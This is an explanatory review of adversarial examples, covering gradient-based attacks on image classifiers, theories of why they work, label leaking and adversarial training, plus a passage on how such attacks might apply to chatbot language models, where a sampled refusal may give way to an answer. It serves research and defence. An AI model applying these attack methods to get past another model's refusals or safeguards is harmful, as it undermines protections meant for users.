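# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and in text generation

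## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong or unwanted output. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have built such inputs for spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that the altered input must still resemble a valid one to a human, which suits pictures better than text.

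The attack on image classifiers needs a correct answer to push the model away from. This makes it hard to apply to a language model that writes free text, where there is no single correct answer.

### Image classifiers and their loss

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one per pixel (or three per pixel for a colour image), and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values and there are ten classes.

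A neural network computes these probabilities from the pixels and from its weights, the numbers set during training. It first produces one raw score per class. A final step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the classes are cat, dog and ostrich, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

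The true label is the class that people have assigned to the image as correct. The usual measure of how badly the classifier does on that image is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(true label | image)

If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. If the top two scores were swapped, so that "dog" ranked first, the probability of "cat" would drop to 0.24 and the loss would rise to 1.41. As the probability of the true label approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. The other classes affect the loss only by reducing the probability of the true label.

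Training and attacks both use the gradient of this loss. A gradient gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights. It holds the image fixed, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives each pixel a number whose sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. An MNIST digit has 784 of these numbers. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes these efficiently. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses them in the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs only one such computation per image.

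### What the attacker may change, wants and knows

Without some limit on the changes the exercise is empty. An attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). For images it is usually a max-norm budget, which means that no single pixel may move by more than ε, although all of them may move by that much at once:

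|new value − old value| ≤ ε, for every pixel

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that digital images often store a pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier has no good reason to answer differently when every change is finer than that. Experiments allow larger changes. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as an example of the simple limits in early work. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to a quarter of the full range, reasoning that those digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily.

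The budget also keeps the true label valid, because a small enough change doesn't alter the subject of the picture. The label people gave the original is still correct, so nobody has to inspect the altered image to label it. Small pixel changes are not the only way to fool a classifier, and Rando and colleagues call withstanding them a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output within the budget. Its objective (the quantity the attacker tries to maximize or minimize) is the loss on the true label, which the attacker tries to raise. A targeted attack seeks one output chosen in advance, so the attacker tries to lower the loss on that chosen label instead. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the formulas for the two differ only in a label and a sign. In older security papers, "targeted" often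 refers to the choice of victim, so Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, prefer the terms "specific" and "generic" errors.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and so compute the input gradient exactly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. Few real attackers know that much, but the case is worth studying because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

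Black-box attackers can also find adversarial examples. If a system returns a probability for each class, an attacker can estimate the gradient by trying different inputs. If it returns only the winning label, the search is harder but still possible. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of pictures it was trained on.

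### From spam filters to photographs

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email would get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. In 2013 two groups independently found a more general method, which was to write down an objective, compute its gradient with respect to the input, and follow that gradient. Many papers date the field to 2014, when attacks on deep networks began to draw wide attention, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

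In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues mainly attacked software that detects malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. The attacker could only add content to a file, because removing content tends to corrupt it. Against linear classifiers, five to ten additions were enough to pass off nearly every malicious file as harmless. An attacker who could not read the classifier's weights did only slightly worse. This attacker trained a stand-in on 100 files labeled by the real classifier, and attacked the stand-in instead.

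Neural networks resisted longer in these tests because their output score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. The search progressed again when Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate files. A model can therefore look robust only because the attacker's objective gives a poor gradient.

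The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. This is a targeted attack in which the attacker minimises the size of the change instead of capping it. They ran it on AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, and displayed a random selection of pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly before the attack and all labelled as ostriches after it. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps of an 8-bit pixel.

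Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on that same scale from 0 to 1, to handwritten digits, until a person could hardly read them. The network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change causes the harm, and the input gradient is one way to find that direction.

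They also tested the altered images on networks that had not been used to make them. An altered image that fools one model often fools others too, a property known as transfer. To measure transfer, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. The table gives the error rates on digits they had altered to fool one network trained on the first half.

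| Network that receives the altered digits | Smallest change that fools the original network (about 0.06) | Same change, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different layer sizes, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% |
| Same layer sizes, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% |

Random noise of either size left the error below 3%. So adversarial examples can transfer even between models that share no training data, but a change barely large enough to fool the model it was made for seldom fools another. Kurakin and colleagues found that attacks that take many small gradient steps transfer somewhat less well than attacks that take a single step.

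A black-box attacker can't compute the target's gradient but can use transfer instead. The attacker trains a substitute model, much like the stand-in in the PDF example, attacks it with full white-box access, and sends the result to the real target. Why this works is still only partly understood. Several studies that Vassilev and colleagues survey found that different models have overlapping boundaries between classes, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work that links transfer to perturbations aligning with a model's weights.

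### Language models

A language model also turns an input into probabilities, and at each step it is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

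To write a reply, the system repeats this step. It picks a token, adds it to the text, and has the model compute a fresh set of probabilities, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(reply | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The loss on a reply is the negative logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the losses on its tokens. An attacker with white-box access can compute this loss for any reply they choose.

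*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a text to a distribution over possible responses. This distribution is the counterpart of the classifier's list of class probabilities, but it covers vastly more outcomes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences, and the softmax gives each one a probability above zero.

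A user receives one reply, so a decoding method has to choose it from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In principle, it always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but it may miss the most probable reply. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A, so its reply has a probability of at most 0.18, while the best reply starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

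Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line on which each token takes up a length equal to its probability. The dart is most likely to hit the most probable token, but it may not hit it often. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at each of seven steps, the dart hits it at all seven about once in 270 tries. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, and this was the default in the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before drawing.

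Under greedy decoding, a prompt always gets the same reply, so an attack either works or fails. If replies are sampled instead, the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next, so an attack has a probability of success.

The image attacker starts from a photograph that people have labelled "dog" and tries to make the classifier give "dog" a low probability. Rando and colleagues call that objective clear and the corresponding goal for language models unclear. Robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved by their account, but the clear objective has at least let researchers agree on whether an attack worked. The attacker of a text generator may have the weights and a gradient for any loss, and still not know which output to make unlikely. During training, the next token of an existing text served as the label, but a new request to a chatbot comes with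 no such text. The attacker could lower the probability of the model's most likely reply. If that reply is a polite refusal, though, the probability may simply move to the same refusal in other words.

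## How does raising the loss on the correct label fool an image classifier?

The input gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, so the attacker can choose a change to the whole image without searching through all the possible ones. Even if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit could only go up or down by ε, there would be about 10²³⁶ combinations.

### A single step

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues starts by replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation around the original image. Write g for the gradient at a pixel and δ for the change to that pixel. For an image with n pixels,

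loss(altered image) ≈ loss(original image) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible sum, with every δ between −ε and ε. The max-norm budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise each term by itself. Where g is positive the best choice is δ = ε, and where g is negative it is δ = −ε. Either way the term becomes ε|g|. The best change is therefore

δ = ε × sign(gradient)

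and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of all the |g|. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however little it matters on its own.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. For example, a classifier with two classes might take 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 grey picture. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and gives the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the original picture's score is 2, and ε is 0.03. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, changing each by ε. Each change lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3, from 2 to −1.

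| Change to the picture | Score | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.03 in a random direction | about 2 ± 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.03 in the direction of the gradient's sign | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

With random signs, the 10,000 contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a typical size of 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. Because the budget ε doesn't depend on the size of the picture, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

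The straight-line approximation greatly underestimates the rise in loss in this example. At a score of 2, the loss rises by about 0.12 for each unit the score falls, so the approximation predicts a rise of 0.36 for the 3-unit drop, but the actual rise is 1.19. The direction of the change is still exactly right, because the loss depends on the picture only through the score, and no other change within the budget lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this method on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

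The method has no such guarantee on a deep network, but it worked there too. On all ten MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, a maxout network, a deep model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of them with an average confidence of 79.3%. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet gave to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet classifies images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and this ε is roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels.

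A larger budget doesn't always make a single-step attack more effective. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 of the 255 grey levels. In another paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the same three researchers found that accuracy fell to nearly zero only as the budget ε approached 128, by which point people could not recognise the pictures either.

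### Many small steps

The gradient at the original image describes the loss close to that image. Once the pixels have moved, the slopes are different, and some pixels would now do more damage by moving back. The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the paper on the physical world, recomputes the gradient as it goes:

next image = clip(current image + α × sign(gradient at the current image))

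The step size α is much smaller than ε. If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, clipping reduces the change to ε. Clipping also keeps all values between black and white. In the experiments, α was one grey level, and an attack with an ε of 16 took 20 steps, so it needed 20 gradient computations instead of one.

They also ran a targeted version, which lowers the loss on whichever class the network considers least likely, because they considered many untargeted errors on ImageNet uninteresting, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The table gives error rates from Kurakin and colleagues at ε = 16. Both networks are Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images, but they were trained from different random starting weights.

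| Attack | Error of the network under attack | Error of the second copy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 65% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 51% |
| Iterated steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% |

The attack that was strongest against the network it targeted transferred worst to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks are too closely fitted to one network's weights, though they did not test this.

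Most later work uses the version called projected gradient descent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the budget, take the same kind of signed steps, and project the image back to the nearest permitted point after each step. Under a max-norm budget, this projection is the clipping described above, so the random start is the main difference.

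Starting from a random point lets an attacker repeat the search and check whether it reaches a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For any one image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The altered images were far apart, and the changes that produced them pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. An image therefore has many different adversarial versions with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than theirs. They acknowledge that their runs could have missed isolated points with a much higher loss.

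The extra steps matter most when testing a defence. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8 grey levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. Testing with only the single-step method would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

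### Which loss to use

The true label tells the attacker which output to make unlikely, but there are still several quantities that could express that aim. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven of them. Their attacks were targeted and looked for the smallest successful change, so the attacker minimised a sum:

size of the change + c × objective

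The constant c sets how much weight the objective gets, and Carlini and Wagner tuned it separately for each attack. Some of the seven objectives use the softmax probabilities, while others use the raw scores that go into the softmax. They settled on the highest raw score of any other class minus the raw score of the target class, which counts as zero once the target class has the highest raw score.

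The table shows four of the seven on MNIST, with target classes chosen at random. The size is the Euclidean length of the change, averaged over successful attacks only.

| Objective | Attacks that succeeded | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Gap between raw scores | 100% | 3.47 |

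Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives and report a threefold difference in quality between best and worst. But in their own figures, cross-entropy always succeeded, with changes about 25% larger than the best objective needed, while two of the objectives based on plain probabilities failed on roughly half the images. The small average change for the probability gap covers only the easier half of the images. The network, images and search procedure were the same for every objective, so the differences come from the objective alone.

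Carlini and Wagner trace the failures to the softmax. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's raw score rises almost steadily, with a correlation above 0.9, but its probability does not. If the target starts 14 points behind the leading class, its probability is a little under one in a million. Closing the gap to 13 is a fourteenth of the way to success, yet it raises the probability by less than two millionths. An attack that follows the probability therefore gets almost no signal at first and a very strong one near the end. They measured average slopes of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which differ by a factor of about half a million. No single value of c suits both ends of the path, and they give the same reason for why cross-entropy did worse.

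As in the early PDF tests, a better objective exposed a weakness that earlier attacks had missed. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which used the raw-score gap in their objective, found an adversarial example for every image tested on distilled networks.

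The choice of loss matters less in other settings. Mądry and colleagues put Carlini and Wagner's loss into projected gradient descent and ran it for 30 steps against their resistant CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 46.8%, against 45.8% for 20 steps with ordinary cross-entropy. One likely reason is that a signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so even a very small slope moves every pixel by the full step. A fixed budget also leaves no constant c to tune.

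### Are neural networks too linear?

The classifier with 10,000 weights is vulnerable because it is linear and has many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, whereas the usual guess at the time was extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the raw scores of a ReLU network are an exactly linear function of the pixels.

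Several of their experiments fit this account. When they moved a test digit along the attack direction, the raw scores followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answer held over a wide range of distances. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits, so the networks largely shared the weakness and averaging did not remove it. A radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near certain stored points, misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

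The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. If differently trained networks all approximate the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When an example also fooled a softmax classifier, that classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the shared errors, but not all of them.

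Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption directly. Their algorithm finds every point on the line between two images at which a network passes from one linear piece to another. They found many pieces between an image and its adversarial version, which would lie on the same piece if the assumption held literally. For normally trained networks in one set of tests, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction, although on about a quarter of the lines it crossed no more than the random direction did.

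Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Crossing many pieces would have done little harm to the linear account if their slopes had been nearly the same. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, but if excessive linearity were the cause, we would expect these networks to be less linear.

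This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's nearly steady raw scores. A gradient has one entry per pixel, and most of those entries can change while their combined effect along one line stays fairly even. Carlini and Wagner's lines are also short because they looked for the smallest successful changes.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far the linear prediction holds in image encoders, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers before any classification. They moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures in random directions and recorded how far each could go before the prediction was off by more than 10% in size or direction. The median distance was below a third of a grey level in all seven main encoders, and shorter still in the directions to which the encoders were most sensitive. Typical attack budgets are many times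 larger. Adversarial training did not lengthen the distance in the ResNet-50 networks they tested, which is in some tension with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that resistant networks are more linear.

The fast gradient sign method can work without an accurate linear prediction, however. Szymkowiak and colleagues also examined ODIN, a technique for spotting unfamiliar images that takes one signed gradient step of about a third of a grey level to raise the network's top probability. The probability moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. A single attack step can work in the same way, because the signs are useful even where the slopes are wrong. At larger distances the signs become unreliable too. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image, for which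 the linear prediction was a fall in the loss.

Local linearity does explain adversarial examples in some networks, and there is a proof of this. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) considers a network with a single output whose sign decides between two classes. The argument rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- the output is at most a in size;
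- its gradient has a length of at least C;
- within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

The slope is then always at least 2C/3 along the path of an attacker who follows the gradient downhill, so the output falls by at least 4a/3 over a distance of 2a/C. This drop is more than a, so the output changes sign and the class changes.

The third fact is a milder form of the linear assumption, and training seems to weaken it. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that in ConvNeXt-T, a common architecture, the linear prediction held for a median of 13.2 grey levels with random weights but only 0.12 after training. In ResNet-50 the distance was already short before training, at 0.26 grey levels, and fell to 0.15 afterwards. A proof about most networks of a given design may therefore not explain what goes wrong in the trained networks people use.

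### Real but fragile features

The linear account explains how many small changes add up. It does less to explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that an attacker can reverse so easily. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns do predict the label. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, whether or not a person can see it.

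"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(image) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change for each image. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on ordinary images and a negative one under attack. The score in the example with 10,000 weights would be such a feature if it averaged 2 in favour of the correct class, since the attack turns 2 into −1.

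Their main experiment trains a network on such features alone. They slightly altered a picture of a cat, for example, until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, then labelled it "dog". They did this to the whole training set, so every picture looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

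| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on unaltered images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row has the lowest accuracies but is the strongest evidence. Under its fixed rule, every cat might be labeled "dog", so a network that relied on the visible features of a cat would call real cats dogs and do worse than chance. With random classes, a network can still learn a little about the correct class from the visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who obtained a small amount of accuracy from this effect alone.

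In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was also considerably resistant to attack. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, and training on the same kind of photographs would give different networks the same fragile features. This gives another explanation of transfer, which they tested with five architectures. The architectures that learned most from images altered to fool a ResNet-50 were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

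Several initially sceptical research groups tried to refute this result but ended up replicating and extending it, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the debate. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images and again finds that classifiers can do better than chance using fragile features alone.

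This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and argues for treating them separately from attacks on fragile features. Fragile features can also cause errors without an attacker, because a feature that is useful on average can still mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which attack-resistant networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to fragile features that point to the wrong label.

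Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so changing one disturbs others, and an attacker could exploit that interference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that in very small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only the second effect, so it remains unclear whether superposition causes the vulnerability there or merely changes along with it.

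The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, because each one that an attacker can flip adds to the loss, and because those features interfere most with the rest. On this view, superposition drops because the network has fewer features left to store, so they overlap less.

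*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the set of all images a network assigns to a class extends in far too many dimensions, which would put some part of the "ostrich" set close to almost any photograph. The paper contrasts this with an older idea, that networks fail only just outside the set of realistic images, which can't be the full explanation because earlier work found adversarial examples among realistic images too. If the newer account is right, removing adversarial examples would require greatly reducing the number of dimensions in these sets.

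## Can an image attack work without the correct label?

Most of the attacks on image classifiers described so far alter a picture to make the classifier less likely to give it the label that people chose. Researchers had that label for every picture in their test sets, but by the end of 2016 several had stopped using it to build attacks.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's current label, so its algorithm doesn't need the correct label. The algorithm treats the boundaries around the current class as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, the perturbation's Euclidean length averaged 0.19% of the image's. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that attacking the predicted label is the same as attacking the true label whenever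 the classifier is right.

### Label leaking

Using the true label to make an attack can also spoil an experiment. Kurakin and colleagues found this while using adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures so that it learns to resist them. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in batches of 32 pictures, replacing 16 in each batch with attacked copies. The table gives the accuracy of two such networks, each tested with the one-step attack it was trained on. Budgets are in grey levels.

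| Attack used in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the true label (fast gradient sign method) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

In the first row, the attack raises the network's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. A one-step attack changes the picture using a simple, predictable formula that depends on the network, the picture and the true label, so the change contains a clue to the label.

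An attack that uses the correct label can leave a clue to that label in the picture. Against a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the attack adds one fixed pattern to every picture of the first class and subtracts it from every picture of the second. The linear classifier can't use the pattern to identify the class, because the pattern always pushes its score the wrong way, but a deeper network can learn to detect the pattern and infer the class from it.

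Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not. They also found leaks in the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. Leaks were most common at ε = 0.3, where 79 of the 10,000 test digits had leaked labels. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks removed.

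He, Li and colleagues tested the idea of a clue more directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023). They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. In the 23rd round of training, the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks collapsed. It then correctly classified 99.3% of pictures altered by one-step attacks, but only 75.9% of unaltered pictures and 0.1% of pictures altered by multi-step attacks.

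They then gave each picture a random label and computed the one-step change from that label. A network unaffected by the change would predict the random label 10% of the time, and a working attack should lower that figure. The collapsed network predicted it about 40% of the time. A network trained at 16 grey levels predicted it more than 90% of the time, so it was mostly classifying the perturbation instead of the picture.

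Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, suggest a rival explanation, that the attack overshoots. They trained a 110-layer network only on steps towards the least likely class, so none of the changes used in training were built from the true label. It still scored 95.2% under the fast gradient sign method at 16 grey levels, compared with 92.3% on unaltered pictures. In a smaller network, they found that after a change of one to three grey levels, the gradient pointed slightly against the original gradient, on average. Going further in the original direction would then lower the loss again.

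The two accounts may describe the same behaviour. When He and colleagues gradually enlarged a one-step change, small versions fooled the collapsed network, and only versions close to the full budget made it output the label used to compute the change. The attack that needs no true label reduced the accuracy of Na and colleagues' network from its level on unaltered pictures to 90.7%.

Kurakin and colleagues saw no leaking with iterated attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognise. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also reports no leaking in networks trained with projected gradient descent. But He and colleagues could produce the same collapse with iterated attacks that took few steps or large ones.

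### Letting the model choose the class

Kurakin and colleagues advise testing a network with one-step attacks that use the network's most likely predicted label instead of the true label. Any clue the attack leaves in the picture can then only indicate the network's own prediction for the unaltered picture, so the clue can't raise accuracy above its level on unaltered pictures.

This removes the absurd result but may leave the false reassurance. If the networks that He and colleagues trained follow a random label, they would presumably follow a predicted one too. A one-step attack using the predicted label would then seem harmless, while a many-step attack would still reduce accuracy to almost zero.

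"Adversarial examples in the physical world" (Kurakin et al.) describes an attack that doesn't need the true label either, because its target is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A randomly chosen target class also works, since with 1,000 classes it will rarely be the true one.

The choice matters a great deal in training. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with several one-step attacks and tested each version with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true label:

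| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Away from the predicted class | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |

They recommend using the predicted class for testing, but training with it gave almost no protection. This is odd, because for most pictures the predicted class is the true class. For training they recommend a random or least likely class, but this protects only against one-step attacks. Against an attack that takes repeated steps towards the least likely class at ε = 16, a network trained this way had 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary one.

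### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, had a different reason to avoid the true label. They wanted to train on unlabelled pictures, mainly to reduce mistakes on ordinary pictures. They replaced the true label with a virtual label, the model's own prediction on the unaltered picture. They kept the full list of probabilities, so if the model is 80% sure of "cat", the virtual label is 80% "cat".

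Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on the unaltered picture and store its output probabilities, p.
2. Find the change, of Euclidean length at most ε, that moves the model's output q on the altered picture as far as possible from p.
3. Adjust the weights to bring q back towards the stored p.
4. If the picture has a true label, lower the ordinary loss on it as well.

The second step needs a measure of the gap between two lists of probabilities. Miyato and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

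KL(p, q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … , with one term per class

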